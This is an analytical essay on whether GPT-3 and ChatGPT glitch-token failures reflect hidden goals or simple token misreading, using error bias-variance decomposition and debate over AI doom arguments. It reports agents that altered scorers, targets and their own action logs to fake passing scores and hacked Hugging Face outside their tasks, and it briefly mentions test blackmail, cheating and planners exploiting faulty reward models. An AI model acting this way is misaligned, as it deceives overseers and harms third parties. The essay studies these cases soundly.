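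The evidence suggests that the models were not avoiding particular names. A model avoiding a name should react the same way however the tokenizer splits the text, because the name is still there. But in 2023, text-davinci-003 repeated "GoldMagikarp" when a leading space changed how the tokenizer split it. In later open models, Tang and colleagues removed most failures by changing only the tokens.

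A defender of the argument could reply that the model avoids entry 43453 rather than the name. Developers can train a model to react in a special way to a chosen trigger, but this takes training examples that contain the trigger, and an under-trained token has hardly any. Training could have taught the model a general reaction to unreadable input, such as asking the user to repeat it, but that would not require a wish to hide any particular string.

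The early experiments hardly tested whether a model would try new tactics when a user blocked its old ones. The twelve requests drew different answers, but each was a separate prompt, so the model had no record of a failed excuse and can't have been changing tactics in response. Li and colleagues came closer to blocking the excuses by writing the start of a cooperative answer for the models. The models still got many strings wrong, but a model that can't read a token would also fail here, so the result favours neither explanation.

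Vice's follow-up question, which asked who TheNitromeFan was, is more informative. An evasive person could have claimed never to have heard of him. ChatGPT talked about the number 182 instead, so it apparently misread the token the same way again.

GPT-3 also wrote some of the supposedly forbidden strings without being asked for them. It answered a request for "EStreamFrame" with "SpaceEngineers", but when asked for "SpaceEngineers", it invented a spelling. Requests for "EStreamFrame" and "PsyNetMessage" both produced answers containing "?????-?????-". A model with the goal of suppressing these strings would have had no reason to produce them unprompted.

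The replies varied, but none contained the requested string. Rumbelow and Watkins made their list by discarding the tokens that the models repeated correctly, so this shared outcome follows largely from how they chose the tokens. Some replies also contained part of the string, and these look like failed attempts to copy it. The model answered a request for " TPPStreamerBot" with "The string is 'TPP practition'" and turned "InstoreAndOnline" into "Inst unintention".

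### Inability, habit and refusal

The clearest case of refusal would be a model withholding a string it could easily write. The fragment "bsite" looks like an example at first, because ChatGPT could write it in other contexts but changed it to "website" when asked for it alone.

When a user asked ChatGPT to write "bsite", it wrote "website". This makes no sense as a refusal to write the fragment, because "website" contains it. A habit of completing words is a better explanation. In ordinary text, "bsite" nearly always ends a longer word, and training on people's ratings may have strengthened the tendency to complete it, because users usually want an assistant to correct typing errors.

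The failure with " SolidGoldMagikarp" is closer to inability. Neither "distribute" nor the words that text-davinci-003 associated with the token contained any recognizable part of the name. The researchers soon suspected two separate problems, one with endings such as "acebook" and "ertain" and another with strings such as " SolidGoldMagikarp".

GPT-4's response to a slur in the tests by Li and colleagues was probably a real refusal. Changing the prompt should have different effects depending on whether a model's behaviour comes from inability, habit or refusal.

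| Explanation | If the request changes | If the same text is cut into different tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't read the token | It usually still fails | It often succeeds |
| The model habitually completes the word | It can write the fragment | It may still complete the word |
| The model refuses to write the string | It may still refuse | It still refuses |

Behaviour alone can't rule out that a model is pretending to be unable, since a good pretence would look like inability. But GPT-J, which another group trained with the same vocabulary, also failed on most of the strings from the list. The shared vocabulary explains this overlap without pretence. Otherwise, both models would have had to pretend to fail on the same strings from game logs and shop labels.

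### A case in which the means kept changing

The published answers to glitch tokens contain nothing comparable to the behaviour of the OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, during a test of hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake and shared the objective of getting a passing score anyway. They found a way to produce the expected answers but believed, wrongly, that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They therefore tried to alter the test's target, the records of their own actions and the scoring process, and attacked Hugging Face to learn more about the scorer. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack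 was outside their assigned tasks. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools that they call "often-unreliable", so some details may be wrong, but the overall pattern is clear. About 700 agents took part, and they kept pursuing the same outcome for days, changing their methods when they met an obstacle.

### Why a reliable answer is weak evidence

The repeated answer "distribute" was an error that did not require a goal. A fixed misreading of one token would produce the same wrong word every time, even if users reworded the request.

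*What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* compared related models and found that they also settled on different wrong words. An inherited fault could explain this, but a wish to hide the username would not explain why each model kept giving its own wrong word.

Consistency at temperature 0 means even less, because that setting should make any answer repeatable, whether it is correct, mistaken or insulting.

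In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure how consistent a model's errors are. They wanted to know whether very capable models will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal. They usually gave a model each task at least 30 times and divided its error into bias, the part that is consistent across runs, and variance, the part that changes from one run to the next.

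Their main version uses logarithms of probabilities, but they got similar results with squared differences, which are easier to calculate by hand. Let *y* be a list with a 1 for the correct answer and a 0 for every other answer, and let *f* be the same kind of list for what the model wrote in one run. If *f̄* is the average of these lists over all runs, then

mean of ‖*f* − *y*‖² = ‖*f̄* − *y*‖² + mean of ‖*f* − *f̄*‖².

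The left side is the total error. On the right, the first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0% if the model always makes the same mistake and approaches 100% if its mistakes average out.

For " guiActiveUn", davinci-instruct-beta wrote "You are a banana" and "You are not a robot" about equally often. With the correct string listed first, *y* is (1, 0, 0) and *f̄* is (0, 0.5, 0.5). The squared bias is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5. Each answer differs from the average by 0.5 in two places, so the variance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The same calculation gives these results for some other answers from 2023.

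| Answers | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT always writes "distribute" | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-3 gives two wrong answers equally often for " guiActiveUn" | 1.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
| GPT-3 always gives the same insult for "?????-?????-" (early 2023) | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-3 repeats "?????-?????-" 97 times and gives the insult 3 times (December 2023) | 0.0018 | 0.0582 | 97% |

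Within a year, the insult changed from a consistent error (pure bias) to an almost entirely inconsistent one (variance), although its wording stayed the same. A change in the model or in OpenAI's systems could explain this without supposing that GPT-3 had a hostile goal in February and lost it by December.

The measure can also make scattered answers look systematic. If the model never writes the correct string and chooses equally among *k* wrong answers, the share from variance is (1 − 1/*k*)/2. Even with a hundred different wrong answers, that share would be only 49.5%. The rest would count as bias, although the model is consistent only in missing the correct answer.

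Hägele and colleagues point out that bias is defined only relative to a target. The table above uses the requested string as the target. If the target were any answer that doesn't contain the string, the first three rows would have no error, because every answer would be a success. So researchers can't use the calculation to discover a goal of avoidance. They have to propose the goal first and then test whether the model keeps reaching it under new conditions.

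The split provides better evidence against a proposed goal than for one. A model that steadily pursues an outcome should usually reach it or at least move towards it, so widely scattered outcomes count against a goal. Varied wording does not, because ten different excuses could serve the same purpose. In their coding tests, Hägele and colleagues measured outcomes by recording which checks the model's program passed. For open-ended safety questions, which had no target, they could measure only how much the answers varied.

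Failures dominated by bias, in which a model makes the same error each time, have been described as "consistent pursuit of the wrong objective". That interpretation needs further evidence in any particular case. When ChatGPT was asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp" and answered "distribute", the error was pure bias, but a misread token is enough to explain it.

Hägele and colleagues' main finding was that when models that reason before answering reasoned for longer or took more actions, variance made up a larger share of their error. This was true of Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family. On science questions, it was true even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which had similar accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but not on the hardest ones. The researchers expect some future failures to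 resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a wrong goal. GPT-3's answers to glitch tokens were often a single sentence with no reasoning beforehand, so we can't infer the cause of those answers from these trends.

### A hostile character without a hostile aim

An insult that begins with a misread token can still affect what the model writes next. After "You're a jerk", the model is more likely to continue in a hostile voice, having learned such voices from novels, films and arguments on the web. In the " petertodd" experiments, a few strange remarks in the prompt were enough to produce long series of threats.

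A chatbot that takes on a hostile character produces unpleasant text. An agent that can send messages or change files might also choose actions that suit the character, and could pursue a plan as a villain in a story does. Its behaviour might then be directed at a goal, even though no goal had triggered it. Researchers could test for this by blocking the agent's first attempt and watching whether it found another way to the same outcome. The insults that Rumbelow and Watkins published stop after one sentence, so they provide no evidence that the model was pursuing a plan.

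On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book about the danger of superhuman AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares distinguish a language model from the characters it plays. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, they describe the model as switching easily between personas. They think the important question is what drives the machinery that selects the "mask".

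Elsewhere on the site, they point out that a model asked to play a sea captain doesn't become one. They use the example to warn against trusting a model because it sounds friendly, but by the same reasoning, a model that sounds hostile isn't necessarily hostile. A glitch token's badly trained embedding could change which persona the model adopts, even if the model has no underlying wish to insult the user. However, researchers know little else about what makes a model change persona, and a harmless explanation for one change doesn't show that other changes are safe.

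### Why an explained malfunction can still matter for safety

The LessWrong reviewer who compared glitch tokens with an unfamiliar written symbol also argued that they are relevant to AI safety, because behaviour on inputs unlike the training data is a central source of risk. This includes the risk of mesa-optimizers, learned systems that plan towards goals of their own. Some people dismiss that idea as too much like science fiction, but the reviewer argued that " SolidGoldMagikarp" would have seemed that way too before people saw it.

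This weakens the argument that a failure can't happen because it sounds absurd, though it doesn't make a mesa-optimizer more likely to have caused GPT-3's answers. The reviewer also warned about hindsight. Glitch tokens seem unsurprising now that people know the mechanism, but hardly anyone predicted them, and the next failure may be just as unexpected. It may also have a different explanation, since Claude Opus 5 produced equally ominous text without any sign of a rare token in the prompt.

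Yudkowsky and Soares cite " SolidGoldMagikarp", but their website doesn't present it as evidence of a hidden goal. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* lists cases that they think fit "alien drives", including blackmail in a test and cheating on programming tasks, but not glitch tokens. A separate section of the site, on how alien AI psychology appears to be, refers readers to the book's discussion of glitch tokens and also mentions a model that kept shutting Minecraft players in a small box to protect them. However, Yudkowsky and Soares treat strange drives as a special case of this wider strangeness, and they argue that unusual situations help to reveal what an AI would pursue once it is more capable.

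Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu reject that argument in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate software engineering and eventually all valuable work. They think the behaviours on the list look human, and that strange reactions to exotic, adversarial inputs such as jailbreaks reveal little about future systems. They see no reason to expect anyone to choose a superhuman AI's inputs to make it fail.

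Their objection to exotic inputs applies fairly well to the early experiments, because Rumbelow and Watkins searched the whole vocabulary for failures. It applies less well to strings that people use for ordinary reasons, such as "fortawesome", which someone might type when asking for help with an icon library. GPT-3's answers could support either the view that the behaviour is human or the view that it is alien, since "You're a jerk" is a familiar human insult and "You are a banana" is a strange reply.

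*jdp reviews iabied* says the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats " SolidGoldMagikarp" as an example of a complication that could distort what a superhuman agent aims for. One commenter objected that glitch tokens are "incredibly weak empirical evidence" for the book's claims. The reviewer replied that the book doesn't use them as evidence for its main claim about how AI goals develop, and that the danger comes from combining such faults with a planner.

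In a made-up example, a planner chooses from a million plans scored by a second model. Ordinary plans score between 0 and 10, but because of a badly trained token, any plan containing a certain odd string scores 50. That string might never come up in conversation. But because the planner picks the highest-scoring plan, it will choose one with the string if even one of the million contains it. A fault affecting one input in a million would then decide the result every time, and the planner would pursue the faulty plan as persistently as any other.

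The planner also doesn't need an adversary to supply the exotic input, because its own search will find it. This is a possible answer to Barnett and colleagues, but how serious the problem is depends on whether real scoring models score such strings highly. jdp says that errors of this kind do occur in reward models, which score answers during training, but gives no examples. The training calculation for glitch tokens predicts that a model will rarely write an absent token, but not how a scoring model will rate a plan that contains one.
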